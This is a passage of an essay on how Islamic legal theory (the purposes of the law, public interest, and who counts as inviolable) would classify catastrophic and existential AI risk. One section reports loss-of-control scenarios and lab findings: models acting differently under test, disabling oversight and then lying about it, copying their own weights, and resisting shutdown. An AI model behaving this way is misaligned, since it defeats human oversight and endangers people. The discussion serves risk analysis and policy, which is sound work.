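# Catastrophic and Existential AI Risk under Protection of Life and Public Interest in Islamic Law

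## The question and the terms of Islamic law it uses

The maqasid al-sharia are the purposes that Muslim jurists see behind the rules of Islamic law. The classical list has five purposes of the highest rank, including the protection of human life. Medieval jurists worked out the list with offences such as murder and theft in mind. In recent years, scientists and some of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that an AI system might kill millions of people or even end humanity. Would a jurist class preventing such a disaster as protecting life, as serving the public interest, as both, or as guarding against something too uncertain to count?

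The classification matters because jurists rank interests and favor the higher over the lower when they conflict. They also usually disregard a harm they judge to be a mere fancy (wahm), meaning less likely than not, so they can dismiss a danger before ranking it.

### Purposes, benefits and harms

For Muslims, sharia is the law that God revealed in the Qur'an and in the Sunna, the words and practice of the Prophet Muhammad. Fiqh is the body of detailed rules that jurists derive from these sources, and usul al-fiqh is the separate discipline that covers their methods. Scholars who discuss the law's purposes start by asking why a rule exists at all. In his introduction to Al-Raysuni's *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law*, Taha Jabir al-Alwani describes their answer, which is that every ruling aims either to bring people a benefit (maslaha) or to ward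 off a harm (mafsada).

Kamali (2021), in *History and Jurisprudence of the Maqāṣid*, traces the list of five to the jurist al-Ghazali, who derived it from the penalties in the Qur'an and the Sunna. He took each penalty to indicate a good that the law protects. Retaliation for murder protects life (hifz al-nafs), and the penalties for theft, adultery and drinking wine protect property, lineage and the intellect respectively. The fifth good is religion, for which the usual example is jihad. Protection of lineage (hifz al-nasl) covers offspring and the continuation of human generations, so it clearly bears on extinction.

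Later jurists argued over the length of the list. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) added honour because slander had its own penalty, and Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) abandoned a fixed number. Both added to the five without removing any, so both kept the protection of life.

Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), who taught al-Ghazali, sorted the purposes into three tiers. Necessities (daruriyyat) are the goods without which society breaks down. The five goods belong here, and retaliation for murder, for example, serves to protect life. Needs (hajiyyat) cover relief from bearable hardships, such as allowing the sick and travellers to break the Ramadan fast. Embellishments (tahsiniyyat) refine conduct, such as wearing perfume to the Friday prayer. Kamali reports an order within the necessity tier, with religion and life ahead of the other three. He also admits that placing an interest in a tier involves "a degree of value judgment",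 and that a need can rise to a necessity when the public at large depends on it.

The necessity tier is easy to confuse with dire need (darura), because the two Arabic words share a root. Dire need is an emergency that temporarily permits what the law normally forbids. For example, a starving traveller who can find no other food may eat pork, but only enough to stay alive. The necessity tier belongs to a permanent ranking of goods, so showing that AI threatens a good in that tier does not by itself permit anyone to break a rule.

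### Four jurists

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), who listed five purposes of the law, distrusted arguments based on benefit alone. He accepted benefit only where it served those purposes.

'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) wrote *Qawa'id al-Ahkam*, a work on the purposes of legal rulings that discusses benefit at length. He argued that every obligation in the law secures some benefit for people, in this world or the next, since God has no need of benefits. He considered preventing evil part of securing benefit.

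Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), of the Maliki school, is the chief classical theorist of the purposes, and modern writers return most often to his *al-Muwafaqat*. He reasoned by induction. He conceded that no verse of the Qur'an declares that God made the law for people's benefit, but held that many verses read together leave no doubt of it. Al-Alwani, in his introduction to Al-Raysuni, quotes al-Shatibi as saying that he "relied upon all-inclusive inferences" and did not confine himself to isolated particulars. Al-Shatibi defined benefit broadly, to include this world and the hereafter, the individual and the community, and living and future generations. But he held that human reason cannot always identify a benefit without revelation, which separates him from a modern utilitarian, who would only add up gains and losses in welfare.

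Ibn Ashur (d. 1973), a Tunisian scholar, took the subject up again in the twentieth century. He wanted the study of the purposes to be a discipline independent of usul al-fiqh, but the contemporary scholar Bin Bayyah considers the two inseparable.

The tradition is less settled than a line of four names suggests. The leading schools never denied that the law has purposes, but reputable textbooks of legal theory left the topic out. According to Kamali, a doctoral candidate at al-Azhar University in the late 1960s had to remove the word *maqasid* from a dissertation title because some of the examiners were suspicious of it. The present enthusiasm for the purposes dates from the 1980s. An argument about AI that rests on them therefore draws on respected authorities, but on a part of their work to which most jurists gave little attention for centuries.

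### From a purpose to a ruling

A ruling (hukm) classifies an act as obligatory, recommended, permissible, reprehensible or forbidden. "Protect life" is a purpose of the law and does not by itself classify any act. A jurist gets from that purpose to a ruling through ijtihad, the reasoned effort to derive law from its sources.

The jurist first looks for a text in the Qur'an or the Sunna that addresses the act. If there is none, the jurist reasons by analogy, identifying the effective cause ('illa) of a known ruling and asking whether the new case shares it. The ban on wine, for example, extends to other drinks that intoxicate. If neither method covers a new technology, a jurist may argue from an unrestricted interest (maslaha mursala), a benefit that no text endorses or rejects. The schools differ on how far to trust such arguments, and al-Ghazali's restriction applies to them. The Zahiris,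 a literalist school, would not use them, since they recognise only purposes that a clear text declares.

Ibn Ashur set four conditions for a purpose of the law. It must be certain, meaning that strong evidence puts it beyond dispute, and apparent, meaning that a jurist can point to it when someone challenges it. It must also be general, so that it serves no particular person or faction, and clearly defined, so that it includes everything that belongs to it and nothing else. Protection of life seems to meet all four easily, but the conditions don't test whether a particular threat to life is real. Whether a given AI model endangers human life is a question of fact, and the jurist has to get the evidence from people who study AI.

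Even when the facts are known, the same purpose can support opposite decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce, point out that some AI capabilities that could help to make biological weapons are also useful in medical research. A health ministry deciding whether to restrict such a tool could therefore cite the protection of life for either choice. Other purposes may complicate the decision further. Kamali has proposed adding economic development, and research in technology and science, to the list of purposes, which would give a jurist who accepts the proposal another reason to let the work continue. The jurist then has to weigh the benefits and harms against each other (muwazana), because it is impossible to secure all the benefits and avoid all the harms at once. This involves asking how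 grave and how likely each harm is, how many people it would reach, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

Kamali writes that the purposes of the law express "a set of values but not actual legal rulings", and he expects them to influence policy, legislation and ijtihad more than the ordinary application of rules. He also complains of writers who call any idea they like a purpose of the law. He proposes that a council of scholars examine a claimed purpose before a government builds policy on it. This seems especially right for AI, because few jurists could assess the technical evidence alone.

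### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables death or damage on a very large scale. Existential AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The two overlap but are not the same. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. If people permanently lost all power over their own future, that would be an existential disaster even if no one died.

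Together, two assessments from 2026 describe three ways such outcomes might come about. The report by Bengio and colleagues appeared in February, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. In the UN report, a panel of scientists and other experts warns that capabilities are improving faster than the means of managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group behind the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

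The usual example of **deliberate misuse** is an engineered pandemic, in which a person or group sets out to cause mass death by disease. They need to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the materials, carry out difficult laboratory work, produce the agent in quantity and release it. The expertise required has always been one of the barriers, and AI lowers it by explaining procedures and helping to troubleshoot failed experiments. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In another, researchers used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Several developers added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

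Experts disagree about how much this changes the danger in practice. Some argue that equipment, regulated materials and the laboratory work itself still stop most novices. Among studies comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet, earlier ones found that AI had little or no effect, while a more recent one found that it helped substantially. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

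**Loss of control.** Loss of control could cause deaths that no human intends. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this requires that a system be able to undermine human control, that it tend to use that ability, and that people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

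The route might begin when developers train a system and it acquires a goal they did not intend. This already happens in small ways. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The system might then pass its safety tests because it can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Its owners might connect it to something critical, such as a power grid or cloud computing, with permission to run code and make payments. When its conduct begins to conflict with what people want, it could evade monitoring, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown. According to Bengio and colleagues, the worst outcome that some experts take seriously is "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Other experts consider the scenario implausible because they think that AI will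 never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

There is laboratory evidence for several of these steps individually. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it identified as its own code and weights (the numbers produced by training that determine a model's behaviour) to a new server. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not combine such steps into a real loss of control. That judgement soon became dated. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was writing that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience was accumulating. Veiga reports that in the same month Anthropic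 and OpenAI both said some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the task at hand.

**Gradual loss of human power.** In the third route, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society that human control wears away without any single moment of disaster. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control. For example, a firm or ministry hands some decisions to an AI system because it is faster and cheaper, and competitors feel pressure to do the same. Staff check the output less and less, a habit that researchers call automation bias, and there is early evidence that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. After some years the institution can no longer do the work without the system, and taking the decisions back would be ruinous. Power then lies with the systems or with the few who own them. The United Nations panel already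 sees a danger of power falling to a few, since the concentration of AI in a small number of firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture".

The early steps of this route are visible now. The last step, at which the loss becomes permanent, is supported by argument rather than observation, and people have recovered power from entrenched institutions before. This route is also the hardest to fit into the classical list of purposes. Mass death, whether from disease or from a system that no one can stop, is the kind of harm that the protection of life was meant to prevent. If humanity survives in full health but decides nothing, the loss is of a different kind, and a jurist would have to place it under another purpose or take a wider view of what protecting life involves.

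## Whether AI catastrophe falls under protection of life as a necessity

A jurist who wants to class AI catastrophe under the protection of life can argue in five steps:

1. Protecting human life belongs to the necessity tier.
2. Protecting life includes preventing deaths before they happen.
3. It includes preventing the deaths of many people together, even from remote and human-made causes.
4. AI could cause deaths of this kind.
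5. So preventing an AI catastrophe belongs to the necessity tier.

Jurists agree that life is a necessity. In *al-Muwafaqat* (translated by Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee as *The Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*), al-Shatibi reports their view that every nation protects the five necessities. Ibn Ashur's *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shari'ah* quotes al-Shatibi's evidence for life in particular: God forbids killing, the texts associate killing with polytheism, murder makes the killer liable to retribution, and a person in danger of starving must eat carrion. By al-Shatibi's inductive method, each of these proofs is only probable alone, but together they are certain. He added that a purpose established this way covers every particular case that shares its meaning, so in his view a jurist does not need a text that mentions AI.

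Whether AI could kill on a large scale is a matter of technical evidence, and jurists must also decide how likely a harm must be before they act on it. If we assume for now that AI could kill on that scale, whether such a catastrophe falls under the protection of life depends on what that protection involves and which deaths it covers.

### Preventing deaths before they happen

Al-Shatibi held that the law preserves each necessity in two ways. It sustains the good, which for life means food, drink, clothing and shelter, and it wards off the loss of that good by removing any disturbance that affects it "or is likely to affect" it. Al-Raysuni explains that this covers both present and anticipated losses, so the classical definition includes prevention. But al-Shatibi's examples of warding off loss of life are retaliation and blood money, which a court imposes after someone has died and which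 prevent deaths only by deterring future killers.

Ibn Ashur defined the preservation of souls much more broadly, as protecting human lives from ruin, "either individually or collectively". Jurists had explained this purpose through retribution, but he called retribution the weakest means of protecting life because it only partly remedies a loss that has already happened. He wrote that the most important means is to prevent harm before it occurs, and gave fighting epidemics as an example. He cited the caliph Umar, who kept a Muslim army out of Syria when plague struck Amwas.

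By his own account, then, Ibn Ashur was correcting the jurists before him. The strong form of the claim, that prevention comes first, is therefore a twentieth-century position. Muslim writers on health now treat it as ordinary. Mohammed (2024), in *Preserving Life and Its Impact on Preventing Infectious Diseases*, applies the purpose to epidemics, particularly during the pilgrimage, when huge crowds gather. She derives hygiene, periodic vaccination, distancing, travel limits and quarantine from it. In its yearbook, the federation of Islamic medical associations, FIMA (2026), looks further ahead and includes pandemic preparedness among the health policies it wants to ground in the five necessities. A ministry that tests AI models for dangers that have not yet caused harm is preparing in much the same way as one that stockpiles masks before an outbreak.

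### The objection from homicide

A critic can reply that the evidence for this purpose consists mostly of rules about one person killing another. Al-Ghazali inferred the purpose from the penalty for murder. Three of the four proofs that Ibn Ashur quotes from al-Shatibi concern killing. Al-Raysuni shows that al-Shatibi also traced the purpose to verses revealed early, in Mecca, that forbid taking life and condemn burying infant girls alive. On a strict reading, this evidence establishes that people must not murder each other, but not that they must guard humanity against every large danger, least of all an accident in a computer system.

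The rule about carrion is the best answer from within al-Shatibi's own list, because it requires a starving person to eat even though no one is trying to kill them. Al-Raysuni also quotes a later passage of *al-Muwafaqat* that lists what preserves life: procreation, food and drink, and clothing and shelter. Retribution for homicide appears there only among the things that complete these, next to a rule against harmful or lethal food. This doesn't fit neatly with the passage in which al-Shatibi uses retaliation to illustrate how the law wards off loss, but on either account the protection of life is wider than the law of murder. Ibn Ashur also considers it a collective duty to rescue a drowning person or put out a fire that is destroying homes, whoever or whatever caused the danger.

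This seems enough to defeat the strict reading, but it is less convincing for remote dangers. Starvation, drowning, fire and the plague at Amwas were all visible and under way when people had to act. None involved an unprecedented disaster from a technology that people were still building. For such a disaster, a jurist has to rely on al-Shatibi's general wording about likely losses and on Ibn Ashur's method for new problems.

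Ibn Ashur advised jurists to ask what general class of benefit a new case belongs to, instead of searching for one similar precedent. He thought that matching cases could go wrong in the evidence for the analogy, in identifying the cause that the two cases share, or in judging how closely they resemble each other. The general classes are certain or nearly so because they rest on many texts read together. By this method, deaths from an AI system belong with deaths from plague, even though they come about differently. He complained that al-Juwayni hesitated over reasoning from general classes and that al-Ghazali wavered, so a jurist who follows those two would be more cautious about using it.

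Deaths that involve human action also fall under the protection of life. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical rules on liability for harm that passes through several hands. A direct causer (mubashir) is liable even if the act was not forbidden. An indirect initiator (mutasabbib) is liable only for an impermissible act with a firm link to the harm. When both are involved, the direct causer usually bears the liability. The paper treats an AI system as a tool that cannot be either, so responsibility falls on the people who design, deploy or use it. Jurists can therefore trace a long chain of causes after the harm has occurred, but a regulator who wants to prevent the harm has to predict that chain.

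The number of victims creates less difficulty. Ibn Ashur held that the law preserves the necessities for individuals and all the more so for the whole community. He said he had in mind social collapse, in which people sink to living like beasts, rather than extinction, which he believed even the most barbaric peoples escape. He allowed, however, that collapse might eventually make a community disappear through mutual killing or conquest. If disorder alone is enough to engage the necessity tier, the death of everyone must be as well, even without the argument that extinction destroys lineage. The usual ranking of religion above life does not change this, since al-Shatibi observed that without people there is nobody to practise religion.

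Ibn Ashur also restricted "souls" to lives that the law treats as inviolable. Jurists disagree about exactly which lives qualify, but an indiscriminate disaster would kill enormous numbers of people who qualify under any definition.

Muslim writers on AI have so far applied the protection of life to smaller dangers. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply it to medical diagnosis and facial recognition but do not discuss mass death or extinction. *The Role of Islamic Ethical Principles in the Development and Deployment* applies it to the misuse of AI in warfare and surveillance. Fazal, in a 2026 article on fatwas and legal reasoning, mentions that some thinkers have called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", but only as an introduction. Extending the protection of life to AI catastrophe looks like a sound inference from al-Shatibi and Ibn Ashur, but none of these three works makes it.

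### The necessity tier and dire need

Even if AI does threaten a good in the necessity tier, it does not follow that governments may do whatever it takes to protect that good. The necessity tier is distinct from dire need (darura), but the Arabic terms are easily confused, and translators often use "necessity" for both. For instance, Islam.wiki's *Darurah*, a popular reference page, gives the best-known maxim on dire need as "necessity permits what is prohibited". A reader who has just learned that life is a "necessity" will naturally apply that maxim to protecting life.

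Dire need lasts only as long as the emergency, unlike a good's rank as a necessity. The basis for dire need is Qur'an 2:173, which excuses a person compelled to eat forbidden food who neither desires it nor goes beyond the limit.

*Dire Necessity and Transformation* (Padela, Furber et al., 2018) examines two grounds on which jurists may accept a vaccine made with pig products: dire need, and a change in the substance so complete that it no longer counts as pork. In 2008 the Indonesian Ulema Council, a national body of scholars, declared a meningitis vaccine forbidden because its maker had used pig products. The council later allowed it on the ground of dire need, but withdrew that permission in 2010 after finding that two other companies made vaccines without pig products. Protecting life remained a necessity throughout, but the dire need ended once there was a lawful alternative.

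Al-Shatibi explained that the ban on impure food protects human dignity, which matters less than life, so a person who would otherwise die should eat such food. The exemption exists because life ranks above dignity, and the emergency determines when somebody may use it.

"Necessity" can mean an essential interest that the law protects, such as life, or an emergency that permits a forbidden act. An official would confuse the two by arguing that AI threatens life, life is a necessity, and necessity permits the forbidden, so the security service may read the private messages of everyone who works at an AI company. The official would still have to show that the danger is present, that no lawful measure would be enough, and that the breach is as small as possible. A hospital would make the same mistake by arguing that its AI diagnosis saves lives and that it may therefore take patients' records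 without their consent. Without this distinction, anyone whose project affects human life could claim an exemption from the law.

Merging protection of life with dire need can also lead to inaction, because someone might conclude that protection of life does not apply until an AI catastrophe is under way. The absence of an emergency means only that ordinary prohibitions remain in force. A legislature needs no exemption from them to fund safety research, require tests before a model's release or license certain laboratories. Dire need would in any case be a poor basis for a permanent regulator, since the permission lapses with the emergency.

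The case is harder if the last chance to prevent a disaster comes before the disaster is visible. The starving traveller may eat forbidden food before he begins to die, because a well-founded fear of death is enough. A jurist could perhaps argue by analogy that the emergency starts when the last chance to act is about to pass. The argument would require strong evidence that it was the last chance, and governments have often been too quick to believe this about other dangers.

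### The rank of a good and the rank of a measure

The argument's conclusion, that preventing an AI catastrophe belongs to the necessity tier, is ambiguous. It follows from the premises if it means that the lives at stake belong there, but not if it means that every measure against the danger does.

Al-Shatibi wrote that each tier has complementary measures, which support its purposes but are not essential to them. Retaliation protects life, for example, and the requirement that the penalty match the offence completes it. Al-Raysuni quotes him as comparing the complement to a means and what it completes to an end, and as insisting that a means can never rank equal to its end. A rule that AI companies must publish a safety report every quarter is not a necessity merely because it is meant to save lives.

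Ibn Ashur's own list supports this. He placed judges, police and blocking the means among the needs, as supplements to the necessities, although he considered prevention the most important way to protect life. His ranking was not firm, since he soon afterwards listed blocking the means among the embellishments. He added that needs are almost as important in the law as necessities. An AI safety agency would probably rank with the police, one tier below the lives it protects but still very important.

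Al-Shatibi held that complementary measures must not destroy what they complete. For instance, jurists try to remove uncertainty from sales, but if they insisted on removing all of it, nobody could buy or sell anything. A law that required proof of zero risk before anyone used AI would raise the same problem, because it would shut down medical systems that keep people alive.

He also warned against neglecting complementary measures as a group. He compared them to a fence around the necessities, and thought that people who get used to crossing the fence will eventually damage what is inside. A developer might skip any single safety test without endangering anyone, but one who skips the tests, switches off the monitoring and has no way to shut the system down is endangering life itself.

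Al-Shatibi made an exception for a feature that a thing cannot exist without, and he ranked it as a necessity. Bowing is such a feature of prayer for someone who is able to bow. A jurist could reasonably put a safeguard in this class if it were the only thing preventing a pathogen-design tool from being used to cause a pandemic. Engineers and biologists would have to judge whether any real safeguard is that indispensable.

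Jurists applied something like this distinction during COVID-19. *Aligning Medical and Muslim Morality* records that they worked with Muslim clinicians to justify closing mosques and suspending Friday prayer. Religion ranks above life, but al-Shatibi counted the Friday congregation as a complement to religion. Closing the mosques for a time therefore gave up a complement of the higher good to protect the lower good itself. To reach that result, the jurists had to look beyond the ranking and consider how much each option would harm the good in question.

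### Three test cases

A pandemic started with the help of AI fits the definition best. In this scenario, someone uses an AI model to help produce a lethal virus and then releases it. Disease is Ibn Ashur's own example of what the law should prevent. The release is also a deliberate killing, so the homicide rules apply, and a critic who accepts only those rules would have to agree that the deaths fall under the purpose. The attacker is the direct causer, and the developer is at most an indirect initiator. That difference affects who pays compensation or faces punishment, but not how the deaths are classified.

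If AI systems ran the economy, the courts and the armed forces, and humans could never take these functions back, but everyone was well fed and safe, the protection of life in its ordinary sense would not cover this loss of control. The sustaining side of al-Shatibi's account would be satisfied because people would have food, clothing and shelter, and the defensive side would be satisfied because nobody would be dying.

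A jurist could argue that the case falls under protection of life because such people would survive only as long as the systems kept providing for them. This argument is serious, but it makes the case one about future deaths, which would then have to be likely enough to count.

Other purposes are more promising. Ibn Ashur wrote that, for the community as a whole, preserving religion includes defending Muslim land and sovereignty. A permanent transfer of power to machines would end that sovereignty. It would also make it impossible to appoint officers to look after public affairs, which he listed among the collective duties. Preserving the intellect might apply too. Ibn Ashur thought that disorder in the minds of a whole community does far more damage than disorder in one person's mind, although he was writing about drink and drugs. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply this purpose to generative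 AI, which they suggest should support human moral reasoning and not replace it.

How a jurist ranks the loss would probably depend on how much of religious and moral life survived. If the systems prevented worship or teaching, it would be easy to argue that the loss belongs in the necessity tier. If they took over only government, the jurist would have to argue from the loss of sovereignty alone. Ibn Ashur feared domination by human enemies as a route to a community's disappearance, and a benevolent machine is not obviously an enemy. The case for the necessity tier still seems fairly good, because a community that can never again correct its rulers has lost something on which all five goods depend. But it requires extending the classical categories, which the pandemic case does not.

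AbuTaleb and colleagues rightly put AI diagnosis under the protection of life, since finding a tumour early can save a patient's life. Medical AI can also endanger life. If a system that helps to judge whether a patient is dead gives a wrong answer, doctors could stop treating someone who is still alive. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) considers such systems and suggests that jurists may need a doctrine for probabilistic evidence from machines.

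A biological AI model might help to find antibiotics or to design a pathogen. A health ministry deciding whether to restrict it cannot settle the question by the rank of the interests at stake, because protecting life is a reason both for and against restriction.

For AI that poses significant risks, AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. The maxim is of limited use here because either side can describe its own concern as the harm. A patient who dies for lack of an antibiotic has also suffered a harm that the ministry could have prevented. Mohammed cites a more even-handed maxim, that one should not remove a harm by means of an equivalent one. To apply it, the ministry has to find out whether the harms are in fact equivalent and whether a milder measure would reduce both. For example, it might be able to give the model to vetted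 laboratories but not to the public.

### One life and all lives

If the number of deaths is to help decide such a choice, many deaths must be worse than one. Qur'an 5:32 may seem to conflict with this. It recalls a decree to the Children of Israel that whoever kills a person, except in retribution for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is as though he had killed all of humankind, and whoever saves a life is as though he had saved all of humankind.

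This cannot sensibly be read as arithmetic, because one death would then equal eight billion. A government would have no more reason to prevent the end of humanity than to prevent a single murder, and a man who had killed once could kill again without adding to his guilt.

The wording does not require such a reading. "As though" expresses a likeness, and two acts can be alike in one respect and very unequal in others. Someone who murders one person and someone who murders thousands both treat an inviolable life as if it were theirs to take. The comparison also works only if killing everyone is the graver act, because a speaker conveys how terrible a murder is by comparing it with something the listener already considers worse. So the verse raises the worth of one life without lowering the worth of many.

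Elsewhere, jurists also consider how many people are affected. Ibn Ashur assumes that numbers matter when he says "all the more so" of the whole community. AbuTaleb and colleagues list several established principles of weighing, including that a benefit to a larger population takes priority over a benefit to a smaller one.

The half of the verse about saving a life gives some further support to prevention. It does not specify the danger, which could be hunger or disease as easily as a murderer, or how close the danger must be. Still, reading pandemic planning into this one sentence would be a stretch.

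The verse limits how far numbers can justify a decision. Because it attaches such gravity to each life, an official cannot treat the patients who would die without an AI-designed drug as a small deduction from a much larger total. Any reason for accepting their deaths must give each one full weight. Comparing numbers is easiest to accept when people are choosing whom to rescue. The verse gives much less support for killing a few innocent people to save many more.

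## Individual, community and humankind in the idea of public interest

Jurists who prioritize benefits that reach more people must still decide whom to count. A company that profits from a risky AI model, the citizens of the state that licenses the model and a farmer on another continent all have something at stake. A jurist's definition of "the public" determines which of their interests are public or private, and whether the farmer counts at all.

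### Public and private interest

Ibn Ashur defined public interest (maslaha 'amma) as whatever benefits all or most of the community and concerns individuals only as members of it. Private interest (maslaha khassa) is whatever benefits individuals directly and society only secondarily. For example, when a mentally incompetent man is wasting his money, a court may take away his control of it (hajr, or interdiction). This preserves the money for him if he recovers, or for his heirs, but the general public has no stake in it.

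Ibn Ashur's example of a public interest is saving valuable goods from fire and flood. The goods usually have an owner, but he reasoned that anybody might later acquire them lawfully, so a fire in a merchant's warehouse makes the community poorer as well as the merchant.

Ibn Ashur thought that the public benefit of a rule is easy to overlook. If someone kills a person by accident, for example, the killer's relatives pay blood money to the victim's family. This most obviously benefits the killer, who keeps his wealth at his relatives' expense. Ibn Ashur argued that the rule also accustoms a whole society to sharing burdens in great calamities, and that a large payment discourages revenge.

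He also sorted interests by the number of people they affect. He called an interest universal (kulliyya) if it equally concerns the whole community, very large numbers of its members or an entire country. He called it particular (juz'iyya) if it concerns fewer people. He found only a few interests that concern all Muslims, among them their sovereignty and land, their unity, and the survival of Islam and the Qur'an. Others, such as courts that settle disputes or treaties that protect Muslim traders in foreign waters, concern a region or a country.

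These two classifications can give different results when applied to AI. If fifty million people get good medical advice from a chatbot, the benefit is universal by number, but each person gains separately, and one can have the advice while his neighbour goes without. Safety from an engineered pandemic is different, because nobody can have it alone. A jurist who looks only at numbers will find it hard to answer a company that cites its millions of users as proof that it serves the public interest.

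Mass death is a public harm whether the public interest is defined as the sum of private interests or as something people hold in common, since it takes very many lives and also destroys what the survivors shared. But if AI systems took permanent control and kept everyone fed and healthy, a jurist who treated the public interest as a sum of private ones could miss the loss of sovereignty.

Ibn Ashur also distinguished obvious benefits from less obvious ones. People pursue food and clothing without prompting, so the law mostly leaves them to it. They hardly notice paved roads or night watchmen until these are missing, and a chronically ill man may never use the road. The law imposes duties and penalties to secure these less obvious benefits, and nobody may give up his right to them, because his right is tied to other people's. Protection from AI catastrophe is clearly a benefit of this second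 kind. A user can accept the risk that a chatbot will give him bad advice, but he cannot accept on his neighbours' behalf the risk that the same company's model will help someone make a virus.

### Whether the public includes all of humanity

"The public" could mean the subjects of one state, the Muslim community or all humankind. Ibn Ashur's work gives some support to each. His examples of interests shared by the whole community are all Muslim ones. But he also wrote that God addressed the law to all human beings, that its general aim is to preserve the order of the world, and that each soul matters to the survival of the human world. *How the Principle of Maslaha can Guide the Foreign Policy*, a modern article on the conduct of Muslim states, takes the widest view and describes religion as ordering society for the benefit of all humans.

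Classical jurists debated a closely related matter, 'isma (inviolability), which is the law's protection of a person's life, property and other basic goods. They largely agreed on which goods it covers, but *Adamiyyah and 'Ismah* (Şentürk, 2002), a survey of the classical works, shows that they disagreed about who has it. Abu Hanifa (d. 767) and the Hanafi school held that people are inviolable because they are human. Al-Shafi'i (d. 820) and most jurists of the Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali schools held that Muslims have inviolability through their faith and that non-Muslims gain it through a treaty with the Muslim state.

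The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi (d. 1090) derived human inviolability from God's purpose in creating people. He argued that God calls on all people, believers or not, and tests them. The test is genuine only if people are free to choose wrongly, and they cannot choose unless they are alive and safe. God therefore gives every human being inviolability, freedom and the capacity to own property at birth, and an infant or an insane person has them as fully as a sane adult. Al-Sarakhsi concluded that the tax on non-Muslim subjects does not buy their safety, because their lives were already inviolable.

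Al-Marghinani (d. 1197) answered al-Shafi'i by arguing that God made human beings to carry the duties of the law, which they could not do if others were free to kill them. Protection therefore attaches to the person, whatever their religion. Property is protected only because people need it to live.

Jurists on the other side cited Qur'anic commands to fight unbelievers, and a saying in which the Prophet says he was ordered to fight people until they profess one God. They added that unbelief is the worst of sins and that Muslims cannot simply allow it. Defenders of the Hanafi view replied that these texts concern wartime, or certain Arab polytheists, and that the Qur'an forbids compulsion in religion. Hanafis hold that an attack justifies war but unbelief does not, and that an enemy who stops fighting regains his inviolability.

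The Hanafi position was less generous in practice than in principle. Its jurists held that every human being has a protection whose violation is a sin, but that only people living in territory under Muslim rule have a protection that courts enforce with penalties or compensation. A foreigner living elsewhere therefore had no remedy in a Muslim court. Şentürk attributes this to the lack of cooperation between medieval governments and believes that modern treaties have removed the obstacle.

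He wants to revive the Hanafi view, which he says most scholars have neglected since the fall of the Ottoman Empire. The research behind his case is thin. In 2002 he knew of only one earlier study devoted to 'isma, by Baber Johansen, and called his own findings preliminary. In a later chapter, *Human Rights in Islamic Jurisprudence*, he contrasts the Hanafi view that rights are innate with the Shafi'i view that a state grants them, using modern terms for a medieval dispute. He also counts al-Ghazali, al-Shatibi and Ibn Ashur among the universalists of other schools. The evidence for Ibn Ashur is mixed, since Ibn Ashur limited the protection of life to "immune" lives and left the definition of those lives to the law books.

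Şentürk concludes that if being human is what makes a person inviolable, every Muslim and every Muslim state must defend the rights of every human being. This goes further than the arguments he quotes. Al-Sarakhsi and al-Marghinani show that nobody may kill an innocent foreigner, but a duty to save that foreigner from somebody else needs another premise. The closest example of such a duty in Şentürk's article comes from India, where Muslim rulers outlawed the burning of Hindu widows because it violated the right to life. Neither the widows nor the people who endangered them were Muslims, but the widows were the rulers' own subjects, not foreigners.

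Under both positions, a disaster that would strike everyone is a public harm of the largest kind, since even a jurist who counts only Muslims and their treaty partners would find them among the dead. The positions differ when the danger falls mainly on outsiders. If a laboratory in a Muslim-ruled state were building a model that could cause an epidemic in a distant country, a Hanafi would say that the people there are inviolable and that endangering them without justification is wrong. A jurist who follows al-Shafi'i would ask whether there is a treaty. Nearly every state now belongs to the United Nations and has signed many agreements, and he could reasonably treat these as conferring protection, but only for as long as the agreements lasted.

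How a state defines the public also affects how much risk it will accept. A ministry that counts only its own citizens may approve an AI model that brings profits home but could harm mostly people abroad. If every government reasons this way, together they will accept more danger than any of them would if it counted everyone. This seems to be the strongest practical reason to treat humankind as the public when the harm is global. It applies to people now alive, and future generations raise separate difficulties.

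### Bearing a private harm to prevent a public one

The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, opens with 99 general maxims that its drafters collected from Hanafi works. Article 26, in the English text of Fandom's *Al-Majalla al Ahkam al Adaliyyah*, reads: "A private injury is tolerated in order to ward off a public injury." The code's example is the incompetent physician, whom the authorities may stop from practising. Kamali (2006), in *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence*, adds the fraudulent lawyer. Both are sane adults who would normally be free to work as they like, and both suffer a loss when a court stops them.

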